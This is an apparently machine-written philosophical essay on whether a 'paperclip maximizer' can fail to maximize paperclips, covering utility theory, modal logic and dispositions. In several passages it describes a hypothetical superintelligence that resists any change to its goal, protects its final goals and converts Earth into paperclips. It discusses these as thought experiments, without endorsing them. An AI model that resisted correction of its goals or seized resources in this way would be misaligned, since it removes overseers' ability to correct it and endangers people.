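# Can a paperclip maximizer fail to maximize paperclips? Preference-based definitions of agency

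## What is a paperclip maximizer, and what does it mean to define an agent by its preferences?

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical agent that takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Writers on artificial intelligence use it as the standard example of a highly capable machine with a pointless goal. It is also a useful example in decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values, because its preferences are easy to state.

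Under the preference-based definition, an agent is something that has preferences and chooses according to them, and its preferences determine what kind of agent it is. A paperclip maximizer is therefore defined entirely by ranking outcomes with more paperclips above outcomes with fewer. Under this definition, "a paperclip maximizer that does not maximize paperclips" may not be a contradiction, although it sounds like one. Explaining why requires the history of the example, its definition and a little mathematics.

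### Where the example comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the paperclip example while arguing that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. It could serve humanity without any wish to rebel, but it could just as well have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. Bostrom later describes how such a machine could arise by accident. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

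Bostrom credits nobody for the example, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has a competing claim to it. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a podcast transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Harris asks whether the thought experiment began with Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answers, though he allows that it could still be Bostrom. He had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly started and found that, if it did start there, he was the first to say "paperclips". A message he sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003 mentions an intelligence bent on manufacturing an infinite number of them. Bostrom's paper came out later that year, but authors write papers some months before they appear, so the dates don't settle who came first. On the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, successive versions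 of *paperclip maximizer* credit Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky alone.

The two stories differ in where the goal comes from. Yudkowsky says he was worried about a machine ending up with a "randomly rolled" set of goals, best fulfilled by some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. In his version, nobody asks for paperclips. He complains that retelling distorted this into a tale about a factory whose AI takes over the universe, and LessWrong's editors eventually renamed their entry "squiggle maximizer" to discourage the misreading. The name "paperclip maximizer" therefore covers agents whose goal comes from a design error, an instruction, or a training process with results its makers never intended.

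### The definition

LessWrong and Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, both define an expected paperclip maximizer as an agent that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. In a more exact version, the agent multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a million seconds is then worth as much to the agent as a million paperclips that last one second each. The simple count is enough for most purposes.

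Because the definition refers to what the agent believes, an agent that is wrong about where the iron ore is can still satisfy it, provided it takes the action it thinks will produce the most paperclips. The definition also allows for a "bounded" maximizer, which has limited powers of search and calculation and may not find the best possible action. The core requirement is that, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the agent always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips. A slow machine that thinks of only two plans and takes the one it expects to make more paperclips qualifies, even if a cleverer machine would have thought of a third.

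An older passage in the LessWrong entry instead defines the maximizer by its goal, describing a general AI that aims to maximize the number of paperclips in its collection. Its behaviour depends on its abilities. With roughly human abilities, it might gather paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky comes closer to describing how to build one. He starts with two questions of fact: how many paperclips result from following a given policy (a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it may meet), and which policy leads to a very large number of them. He says that a system that keeps answering such questions and acts on the answers is already a paperclip maximizer. This procedure doesn't include wanting, unless wanting simply consists in carrying it out.

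### Agents as things with preferences

The definitions above all use the word "agent" or a similar term. In the first version of the LessWrong wiki's page on agents, an agent is an entity with preferences that forms beliefs about its environment, works out the consequences of its possible actions, and takes the action that "maximizes its preferences". Later editors replaced "preferences" with "a utility function" and narrowed the term to "rational agent". They also added a much broader sense, in which an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat would presumably qualify. Philosophers tend to require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, that is capable of deliberation and action.

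The puzzle comes from the wiki's first version, which requires an entity both to have preferences and to act so as to maximize them. Something that had the preferences but regularly failed to act on them would not be an agent, at least on a strict reading. The sensors-and-actuators definition does not have this consequence because it does not mention preferences.

The phrase "maximizes its preferences" is also odd, because a preference is a ranking, not a quantity that can be maximized. The editors' switch to "utility function" fixes this only if the rankings can be turned into numbers.

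### From rankings to numbers

Philosophers usually treat a preference as a comparison made from somebody's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "agent A prefers X to Y" and separates it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. A paperclip maximizer can therefore prefer a universe of paperclips without holding any opinion about whether paperclips are good. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Orthogonality Thesis*. When the machine dismantles a person for raw material, it computes only which action makes more paperclips. It is not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never computes value in that sense.

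The notation A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B; if both hold, it is indifferent. Decision theorists generally want such a ranking to be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as preferable as A and C is at least as preferable as B, C is at least as preferable as A. It is not obvious that people's preferences are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A paperclip maximizer's preferences are complete because it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and any two numbers can be compared.

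If a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, we can assign a number u(A) to each option A so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. Such an assignment is called a utility function. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but over the first half of the twentieth century they came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a numerical record of it. Utility in this later sense does not measure enjoyment, so a machine with no feelings can have a utility function.

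As long as every outcome is certain, only the order of the numbers matters. Uncertainty changes this. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer has two plans. Plan A yields 100 paperclips for certain. Plan B yields 300 with probability one half and otherwise none. Its expected utility for a plan is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If utility equals the number of paperclips, then

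EU(A) = 1 × 100 = 100

EU(B) = ½ × 300 + ½ × 0 = 150

and the machine takes plan B.

That result depends on the spacing of the numbers as well as their order. If the outcomes of 0, 100 and 300 paperclips have utilities of 0, 2 and 3, more paperclips still get a higher number, but plan A now scores 2 and plan B only 1.5. Fixing the spacing requires knowing how the agent ranks gambles, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a method in 1926. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between 100 paperclips for certain and some chance of 300 (with nothing otherwise), and adjusts the chance until the agent is indifferent. For a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips, this happens at one third, since a third of 300 is 100. A machine with utilities of 0, 2 and 3 is more cautious, and is indifferent at two thirds. Only the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature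 scales. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding seven would not change either machine's choices. For the first machine, plan A would score 1,007 and plan B 1,507, so it would still choose plan B.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the calculation has assumed that the agent judges gambles by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this follows from four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences, which abramdemski summarizes in *VNM Theorem*. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles as well as to certain outcomes. Continuity requires that when an agent ranks three gambles, it finds some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't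 change which one the agent prefers. If the machine prefers 300 paperclips to 100, it must also prefer a one-in-ten chance of 300 to a one-in-ten chance of 100, when both gambles have the same outcome in the other nine cases.

The theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Such an agent has the preferences of an expected-utility maximizer, even if it never calculates expected utility.

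This representation result takes an agent's preferences as given and assigns numbers that match them. It leaves open where the preferences came from, and it applies equally to an agent that loves paperclips and one that loves music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes this approach, which derives utility from preferences, from one that takes utility as basic and uses it to determine what the agent should prefer. An engineer who programmed a machine to score outcomes by counting paperclips would be starting from utility. Someone trying to make sense of a finished machine would start from its preferences, and would have to be careful because the derived numbers need not correspond to anything the machine actually believes or desires. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* allows for this possibility but suggests that the best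 explanation of such a neat fit is usually that the numbers do capture the agent's beliefs and desires.

The theorem's axioms constrain an agent's preferences. Conclusions about its behavior require the further assumption that it chooses according to those preferences, unless one defines preferences by choices, as some economists have proposed. Informal accounts sometimes claim more for the theorem. For example, the forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* presents it as showing that anyone with a consistent direction in which they are trying to steer the future must be an expected-utility maximizer.

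### Final goals, instrumental goals and the puzzle

A paperclip maximizer has one final goal, paperclips, which it wants for their own sake. It also has instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it get paperclips. Arbital lists matter, energy and scientific knowledge among these. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns more, even though it has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged.

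The same paper contains the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build.

The older LessWrong text says that if such a machine's utility function is to maximize paperclips, "then it will do exactly that". The wiki's first definition of an agent is something that takes the action that maximizes its preferences. Together, these make a paperclip maximizer that does not maximize paperclips seem like a contradiction in terms.

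Yet the machine that chose plan B and was unlucky did exactly what the definition requires, even though it has no paperclips and plan A would have given it a hundred. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky mocks the kind of argument one could use to insist that anything that fails to maximize paperclips was never a paperclip maximizer. Someone who holds that men are mortal by definition can respond to a thousand-year-old Socrates by saying he was not a man, but Socrates is still alive. Is a machine that wants only paperclips, but does not maximize them, a paperclip maximizer that has failed, or was it wrong to call it one?

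## In which senses is the phrase a contradiction?

The name "paperclip maximizer" can refer to what a machine achieves, what it prefers, how it behaves, what its makers built it for, or what it wanted in the past. The phrase is a contradiction in only some of these senses, so whether a machine that doesn't maximize paperclips has failed or been misnamed depends on which sense people mean.

### Five senses of the name

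In the achievement sense, a paperclip maximizer is something that brings about as many paperclips as it could have. In the preference sense, it is something that ranks outcomes with more paperclips above outcomes with fewer. In the behaviour sense, it is something that acts as if it had that ranking, given its information, whatever goes on inside it. In the purpose sense, it is something that was made to produce paperclips, much as a broken toaster is still a machine for making toast. In the history sense, it is something that once wanted paperclips and has kept the name.

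We also need to define "maximize". In ordinary use, to maximize paperclips is to bring about as many of them as possible, and the table mostly uses that meaning.

| Sense | What makes the machine a paperclip maximizer | What "does not maximize paperclips" denies | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | It brings about the most paperclips it could | That it brings about the most paperclips it could | Yes |
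| Preference | It ranks more paperclips above fewer | That it gets the outcome it ranks highest | No |
| Behaviour | It acts as that ranking would lead it to act | Either that it gets the most paperclips, or that it acts as the ranking would lead it to act | Only if the denial concerns its actions, not their results |
| Purpose | Somebody made it to produce paperclips | That it does what its makers wanted | No |
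| History | It wanted paperclips at some earlier time | That it brings about the most paperclips now | No |

The rows marked "No" describe cases that could conceivably happen. An agent can fail to get what it wants through error or weakness, a machine built to make paperclips can pursue something else, and goals can change.

Every row yields a contradiction if the verb is given the same sense as the noun. "A thing that prefers more paperclips does not prefer more paperclips" is absurd, but nobody who wonders about a failed maximizer is asking about that. Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* recommends catching such slips by replacing a word with its definition. "All humans are mortal", with "human" defined as a mortal featherless biped, becomes the empty statement that all mortal featherless bipeds are mortal. In the preference sense, the puzzling phrase becomes "a thing that ranks more paperclips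 above fewer does not bring about the most paperclips", which is no more contradictory than a chess player wanting to win and losing.

Careful definitions can still mix the senses. Arbital defines the agent by its behaviour, the action it "outputs", but states the core requirement in terms of what the agent "prefers". An agent that always preferred the right action but sometimes output another would meet the core requirement but not the definition.

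### The argument for a contradiction

People who find the phrase contradictory seldom set out their reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. A paperclip maximizer is an agent that prefers more paperclips to fewer. (Preference)
2. By definition, an agent takes the action that maximizes its preferences, as far as it can tell. (**Preference changes to behaviour**)
3. So a paperclip maximizer takes the action from which it expects the most paperclips. (Behaviour)
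4. Whatever takes the action from which it expects the most paperclips maximizes paperclips. (**Behaviour changes to achievement**)
5. So a paperclip maximizer maximizes paperclips. (Achievement)
6. So a paperclip maximizer that does not maximize paperclips is a contradiction.

The phrase is close to a contradiction in the older LessWrong text, which calls a general AI simply "a utility-function-maximizer" and predicts what the AI will do from its utility function.

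Premise 4 is false if "maximizes" means bringing about the most paperclips. The unlucky machine chose the gamble with the higher expected number, which was the right action given its preferences and beliefs, and ended up with nothing. Premise 4 would be true of an agent that knew every consequence of every action, but the definition of a paperclip maximizer doesn't require such knowledge. If "maximizes" instead meant "takes the action with the highest expected number" throughout, the argument would be valid and its conclusion true, but the unlucky machine would no longer count as failing to maximize. The contradiction would cover only a machine that did not take the action it expected to be best.

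Premise 2 has to be true by definition for the argument to work. If agents merely tend to act on their preferences, a paperclip maximizer that didn't would be surprising but not contradictory. Philosophers who try to derive substantial conclusions from the nature of agency have a similar problem. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* considers whether such arguments are bound to be either equivocal or trivial. They might have to be if "agent" is like "game", a view the article takes from Elijah Millgram. Wittgenstein held that games have overlapping similarities but no feature that they all share. If the same is true of agents, premise 2 describes one kind of agent, and something that often fails to act on its preferences might be another kind.

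### Where the word "must" belongs

Suppose that somebody defines the name so that every paperclip maximizer does maximize paperclips. It still doesn't follow that a particular machine must do so. Let P(x) stand for "x is a paperclip maximizer", M(x) for "x maximizes paperclips", and the box □ for "necessarily". The definition supports

□∀x(P(x) → M(x))

or, in words, "Necessarily, whatever is a paperclip maximizer maximizes paperclips." It does not support

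∀x(P(x) → □M(x))

or, in words, "Whatever is a paperclip maximizer could not have failed to maximize paperclips." Logicians say that the necessity has wide scope when the box covers the whole conditional and narrow scope when it covers only the last part.

Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried. If John is a bachelor, it follows that he is unmarried, but not that he cannot marry. If he does marry, he stops being a bachelor and the definition remains true. Likewise, if machine a is a paperclip maximizer, it follows from the definition that M(a), that it maximizes paperclips. Concluding □M(a), that it must maximize them, also requires □P(a), that the machine could not have been anything other than a paperclip maximizer. "Always" works in the same way. If the machine is a paperclip maximizer today, the definition does not determine what it will be next year.

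The mistake is easy to make in English. *'The' Modal Fallacy* (Swartz 1993) gives the example of Swartz's brother Paul: if Paul has one daughter and two sons, then he "has to have" at least one son. Yet Paul didn't have to have any children. The "has to" applies to the whole conditional (wide scope), but English speakers attach it to the statement about the son (narrow scope). They do the same when they say that if a machine is a paperclip maximizer, it has to maximize paperclips. The Fallacy Files' *Modal Scope Fallacy* describes a misleading argument about knowledge whose premise is obviously true only with wide scope, but which is valid only with narrow scope.

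Swartz also asks whether somebody could have murdered your great-grandfather before he had children. The answer is yes if "your great-grandfather" just picks out a certain man, whom Swartz calls Orion, but no if the man must also fit the description, since nobody who died childless is a great-grandfather. "Could the paperclip maximizer have failed to maximize paperclips?" is ambiguous in the same way. "The paperclip maximizer" may refer to a certain machine, however one describes it, or to a machine that must still fit the definition.

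In 1960, W. V. Quine used the example of a cycling mathematician to question whether it makes sense to ask what an object must be like, apart from a description of it. He suggested that mathematicians might be necessarily rational and not necessarily two-legged, and cyclists necessarily two-legged and not necessarily rational, then asked about a person who is both a mathematician and a cyclist. Rini (2010), in *Aristotle's Mathematical Cyclists*, replies that the puzzle depends on reading these claims with narrow scope. On that reading, the two claims about rationality imply that there are no cycling mathematicians, because such a person would be both necessarily rational and not necessarily rational. Read with wide scope, the claims do not imply this.

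Rini shows this with a model of two possible situations. In one, a person is a cyclist and a rational mathematician. In the other, the same person still cycles but is neither rational nor a mathematician. The person is rational in every situation where they are a mathematician, but not in every situation. We can build the same model for the machine. In one situation, its program ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and it maximizes paperclips. In the other, the engineers gave it a program for staples, and it makes staples. The machine maximizes paperclips in every situation where it is a paperclip maximizer, but not in every situation, so □(P(a) → M(a)) is true in the model and □M(a) is false.

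The distinction is much older than Quine. In *De Re et De Dicto*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga reports how Thomas Aquinas used it to reconcile human freedom with God's knowledge of the future. The sentence "What is seen to be sitting is necessarily sitting" is true if it means that, necessarily, whatever someone sees to be sitting is sitting. It is false if it means that whatever is seen to be sitting has the property of sitting essentially, so Theaetetus can be seen sitting and still be free to stand up.

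Someone could defend the narrow-scope claim about the machine by arguing that its goal is essential to it, so that a machine with a different goal would be a different machine. But a definition of "paperclip maximizer" does not establish that claim about identity.

### Arguing from the definition

Participants in LessWrong debates have used definitions to predict what a machine will do. In one thread, a critic summarized a paper by Richard Loosemore as arguing that a superintelligent machine would notice that its programmed goals differed from its creators' intentions and stop acting on those goals. The critic replied that, "tautologically", an agent is beholden only to its own goals. This is true in the sense that an agent's goals are whatever goals it has, but it doesn't show that the agent will keep them.

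An opponent objected that people do change their goals, and gave the example of a Christian who had lost his faith. The critic answered that only lower-level goals had changed. On this view, even a machine programmed to revise its goals would not really change them, because making the revisions would be part of its highest goal. The critic added that humans perhaps had no highest goals. The opponent called this true "in a practically irrelevant sense", which seems fair, since the critic could reclassify any observed change of goal as a change in lower-level goals.

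The critic did allow that outside forces could change an agent's goals, but maintained that an agent able to protect its highest goals would never choose to change them. That claim needs an argument about choice. The forum commenter gerardus mercator offers one, reasoning that a paperclip maximizer that neglected paperclips to look for an objective goal would do badly by its own utility function. Unlike a tautology, this argument gives a reason to expect one future rather than another, but it also rests on assumptions that one can dispute, such as that the agent evaluates every plan by its present utility function.

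Another thread concerned a machine built to improve its handwriting. A participant asked why a superintelligence that could inspect and modify itself couldn't discover that its "terminal" (final) goal was not actually terminal. Someone replied that this was a contradiction in terms, because if the makers gave the machine a terminal goal, that goal was terminal. The participant removed the contradiction by asking instead about goals that only seemed terminal, and added that defining a terminal goal does not show that anyone can make one.

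A further reply gave a way to identify terminal goals. The makers could write the machine's goals in a formal language, and a goal would be terminal if its definition did not refer to any other goal. The questioner doubted that an intelligent system could work like this. They now disagreed about how to build machines, which someone could in principle settle by building one. The criterion also doesn't require a terminal goal to be permanent, so an engineer could later remove it by rewriting the program.

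Sometimes the definition obscures a disagreement about what a machine is maximizing. In the comments on *Clippy, the friendly paperclipper*, a post about an imagined paperclip-making AI, one participant argues that "by definition" an agent cannot improve the value of its current value function by correctly optimizing a different one. This is true of a perfect optimizer, because no available action can score higher on the current function than the one that maximizes it. But it doesn't tell us whether Clippy is a perfect optimizer, or what it optimizes. Another comment denies that Clippy is a maximizer at all. A later one explains that Clippy does maximize the output of its critic network, a part that evaluates how well things are going, but that this output does not directly reflect the state of the world.

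Yudkowsky's *Arguing "By Definition"* suggests that people say "by definition" when someone has cast doubt on the conclusion. Nobody needs to add it when saying that hemlock kills humans, unless someone has seen Socrates consulting herbalists about an antidote. The useful question then is whether the antidote works, and insisting that Socrates is human ignores the new evidence. Similarly, if we heard that engineers had altered a paperclip maximizer's program, the definition of "paperclip maximizer" would not help us find out what they changed.

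### When the orthogonality thesis becomes a tautology

The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, can also become true by definition. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complains that people defend a true but useless version of the thesis and then apply a useful but implausible one. He asks whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have various features, including circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), the goal of maximizing paperclips, and the goal of maximizing phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed in.

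Defenders of the thesis told Geraschenko that circular preferences did not count because they fall outside the space of possible goals. He suspects that a better understanding of intelligence would rule out other goals too. If "goal" means anything our current understanding doesn't rule out, he thinks the thesis is probably false. If it means any goal a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition.

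Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knew of that relied on the thesis would still work if the thesis covered only agents without circular preferences, and that a paperclip maximizer would still be possible. Geraschenko answered that he had meant circular preferences only as an example of how little the number of possible minds proves. He said that one could not show that some integer has two different prime factorizations by pointing out how many integers there are. Yudkowsky conceded that the number of possible minds does not prove his conclusion. He still thought it supported his conclusion, because each possible mind is another chance for "All AIs have property P" to be false and for "At least one AI has property P" to be true. To complete the argument, he relied on further reasons to think that agents with arbitrary goals could be stable.

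Geraschenko is right about the tautology, but it is avoidable. The claim "There could be a highly intelligent agent that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips" could turn out to be false, because it describes the goal without mentioning which goals intelligent agents can have. The paperclip example needs only this claim. His phlogiston case shows that the sense of "maximizer" matters. An agent might want as much phlogiston as possible and never get any, but in the achievement sense everything is a phlogiston maximizer, because nothing can produce any phlogiston.

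### "Then it never was a paperclip maximizer"

Suppose a company has called its machine a paperclip maximizer for years, and one day the machine ignores a free supply of wire. Somebody says it never was a paperclip maximizer. This could be a discovery about the machine or merely a way to protect the claim that paperclip maximizers always maximize.

Yudkowsky's *The Parable of Hemlock* (2008) is about the second possibility. It is a longer version of his joke about the thousand-year-old Socrates, in which a student first uses the definition of "man" to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. When Socrates survives, the student concludes that he is not a man. Both inferences are valid. But if being mortal is part of what "man" means, nobody can be sure that Socrates is a man until he is dead, so the student had no right to predict his death from his being a man. The achievement sense of "paperclip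 maximizer" has the same problem. If paperclips are counted over the lifetime of the universe, nobody could be sure that any machine was a paperclip maximizer until the universe ended.

The reply corrects a label when the speaker can test whether something is a paperclip maximizer without relying on the outcome in question. For example, the engineers might open the program and find that it always ranked outcomes by the company's profits, and favored paperclips only because they were profitable. In that case the machine never was a paperclip maximizer in the preference sense, and the engineers could have found this out before anyone delivered the wire.

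The failure itself can also be evidence. Suppose we are 80 per cent confident that the machine ranks outcomes by paperclips. Such a machine would ignore free wire by mistake 5 per cent of the time, while a machine with some other goal would ignore it 60 per cent of the time. After it ignores the wire, the probability that it ranks outcomes by paperclips is

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25

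So the label was probably wrong. But there is still a one-in-four chance that the machine wants paperclips and made a mistake, and anyone who makes maximizing part of the definition rules that out in advance.

Replying that a machine was never a paperclip maximizer shields a claim from refutation when the speaker withdraws the label only because the machine failed to maximize paperclips, and doesn't admit that the original prediction was wrong. The philosopher Antony Flew illustrated this pattern with a man who says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge and, on meeting one who does, says that he is not a true Scotsman. Someone who predicts that a company's machine will turn the earth into paperclips "because it is a paperclip maximizer" could be wrong. If the machine doesn't do so, the speaker may say that it never was one, but must then admit to having misclassified it and explain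 how to classify the next machine before it acts.

Calling a machine something else does not change what it wants or does. A commenter under MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun The Parable of Hemlock* points out that nothing about Pluto changed in 2006, when astronomers stopped counting it as a planet. The philosopher David Enoch makes a related objection to arguments from the nature of agency. He says that someone who learns that agents must have a certain aim can reply that she is content to be a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks that aim. Likewise, a machine that wants paperclips and often bungles making them might not be a "maximizer" under a strict definition, but it would still want paperclips and might still take the wire next time.

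## Can an agent want paperclips above all and still not make them?

A machine that fails to make paperclips may still want them, but enough failure would make anyone doubt that it ever did. It is easy to believe that an agent wants paperclips if it does its best to make them and something goes wrong between its choice and the result. It is harder to believe if the agent never acts on that goal, and harder still if it sees which action would produce the most paperclips and freely takes another.

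### Doing one's best and failing

Bad luck or false beliefs can keep a good choice from producing a good result, as with the machine that gambled on 300 paperclips and got none, or one that is wrong about where the iron ore is. Other machines know what to do but lack the means, like one locked in a warehouse with a single coil of wire, which might make 400 paperclips and stop. Designers can also impose limits on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people could make an AI system less dangerous by narrowing its knowledge to one domain, restricting its actions, or letting it plan only over a short horizon. Any of these would probably reduce a maximizer's output, and none of them has to change how it ranks outcomes. A machine that cannot foresee anything after Friday may still prefer more paperclips on Saturday, so its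 goal would differ from that of a machine that doesn't care about Saturday's paperclips, although the two might behave identically all week.

Limited computation is a less obvious obstacle. Suppose the machine has to visit 20 mines and wants the order that uses the least fuel. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 2.4 billion billion. At a billion orders per second, checking them all would take about 77 years. A sensible machine might search for a minute and take the best order it had found. It would then be a bounded maximizer, which Arbital still counts as a paperclip maximizer.

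The definition is compatible with all these failures because it doesn't depend on how many paperclips the agent actually makes. Let S be the set of actions whose consequences the agent has evaluated, and let E(N | a) be the number of paperclips the agent expects from action a, given its beliefs. A paperclip maximizer takes the action in S with the highest E(N | a). Bad luck makes the actual number lower than the expected one. False beliefs distort E(N | a), lack of means leaves only poor actions to evaluate, and limited computation leaves good actions out of S. In every case the agent can still take the action in S with the highest E(N | a), so a paperclip maximizer might make no paperclips at all.

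Read literally, this test is too permissive. If S contains only one action, that action has the highest score whatever the agent's goal is, so a machine that never considers more than one plan would pass. If every action has the same score, any choice would pass. A machine that played chess all day would also pass if it believed that chess produces paperclips. To tell these machines from real paperclip maximizers, we have to consider their dispositions, such as what they would do if they had two plans with different scores, or if they learned that chess produces no paperclips.

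### Jammed and switched-off machines

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. A glass can be fragile for a century and never break. If "maximizer" names a disposition, a paperclip maximizer is something that tends, when it has a choice, to take the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. A machine that never leaves its crate could therefore be a paperclip maximizer without ever making a paperclip.

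The simplest way to define a disposition precisely is with a conditional: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), but later philosophers found cases in which an object seems to have the disposition even though the conditional is false.

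Some of these cases involve what Mark Johnston called masks. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if somebody struck it, because the packing blocks the process by which striking breaks glass. Similarly, if a bent rod jams a machine's arm, the machine can still pick the plan that would make the most paperclips and send the right signal to the arm. Removing the rod would be enough to get paperclips from the machine, without any change to its goal.

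A fink, by contrast, changes the disposition itself at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire is dead now, but it would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead just before anything touches it, so touching the wire could never reveal that it had been live.

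An engineer who distrusts a paperclip machine could install a reverse fink, a device that erases the machine's goal whenever wire is delivered and restores it afterwards. Between deliveries the machine would rank outcomes by their number of paperclips, but it would never use the wire. An ordinary fink would instead give the paperclip goal to a machine that had no goal until the wire came. Anyone who tested that machine with wire would wrongly conclude that it had wanted paperclips all along.

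An off switch can act as a mask or a reverse fink. A switch that cuts power only to the motors is a mask, since the computer goes on ranking plans. A switch that wipes the goal from memory when wire arrives is a reverse fink. Most switches cut all power but leave the program in storage. The program then stops ranking and choosing, but would resume both if the power came back. This seems more like a mask, and the machine like a sleeping chess player who still wants to win tomorrow's game.

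David Lewis proposed an analysis that handles finks. A thing has a disposition, he argued, if it has some intrinsic property (roughly, one that depends on the thing alone) such that, if the test conditions held and the thing kept the property for long enough, the property and the conditions would together cause the behaviour. For the machine with the reverse fink, that property is the stored program. If the machine kept its program when the wire came, it would make paperclips, so it is a paperclip maximizer until the fink acts. The jammed machine is harder to handle because it keeps its program throughout and still makes nothing. For such cases, Lewis suggested specifying the conditions more precisely. The glass is then disposed to break when struck without packing, and the machine is disposed to make paperclips when nothing blocks its arm.

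Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple conditional in the same way. They say the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. This makes some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings, so two otherwise identical machines, one with a rod in its arm and one without, would differ in what they are disposed to do when they receive wire. That matters for a theory of dispositions but not much for the question about paperclips. Both sides can agree that the jammed machine would make paperclips if somebody removed the rod, and it would be odd to require more than that before saying the machine wants paperclips.

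Whether the obstacle can be part of the machine matters more. Suppose the program contains an instruction that halts the machine whenever it is about to bend a wire. Some philosophers, including Randolph Clarke, think a thing can contain its own masks and finks, in which case this could be a paperclip maximizer with a fault. Choi denies that a thing can contain them, so he would say the machine lacks the disposition.

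On the dispositional view, therefore, a machine can have a goal and fail at it for as long as it exists, provided that it would act on the goal if the obstacle were gone. But the view needs a way to distinguish removing an obstacle from building a different machine. Deleting one faulty instruction looks like a repair, whereas replacing ten thousand looks like building a different machine, even if the result makes paperclips.

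### Wanting with no tendency to act

The jammed machine at least tries to make paperclips. In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, who cannot even try to do anything. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his account of these intelligent, sentient beings, who live rooted to the ground and are "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have beliefs, emotions and desires, and may long for rain, but they cannot act. If such creatures are possible, wanting something is not the same as being disposed to bring it about. The same post discusses Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who hold that a desire is a disposition to act. The Weather Watchers are a troublesome counterexample to their view.

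*Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) defends Strawson with desires that people actually have. We may want the past to have gone differently, or want the sun to shine on some date in the far future. No action would help, and we aren't disposed to try any. An opponent could reply that these are idle musings rather than real desires. So Milligan imagines a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is really H2O. The man wants his friend to be right. If he understands the paper, he therefore earnestly wants Torter to be H2O, although he can't change what Torter is made of.

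A better defense of the dispositional view is that the man does have a disposition to act, but its conditions include believing that some action could help to make Torter H2O. He would surely act if he believed this. Likewise, a Weather Watcher would presumably do a rain dance if it had legs and thought that dancing worked.

Milligan thinks this stretches the conditions too far. With no limit on them, he could claim a disposition to create universes whenever somebody turns him into a suitable deity. Strawson's limit is that the conditions cannot include turning a thing into an agent. A pile of the chemicals in Milligan's body has no disposition to applaud at the end of an opera, even though it would applaud if something arranged it into Milligan. But we can't exclude every change in the agent, because Milligan himself applauds only after he comes to believe the opera is over, which is a change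 in him. Giving someone a belief about Torter isn't clearly a different sort of change, but giving a Weather Watcher legs looks much more like making a new agent.

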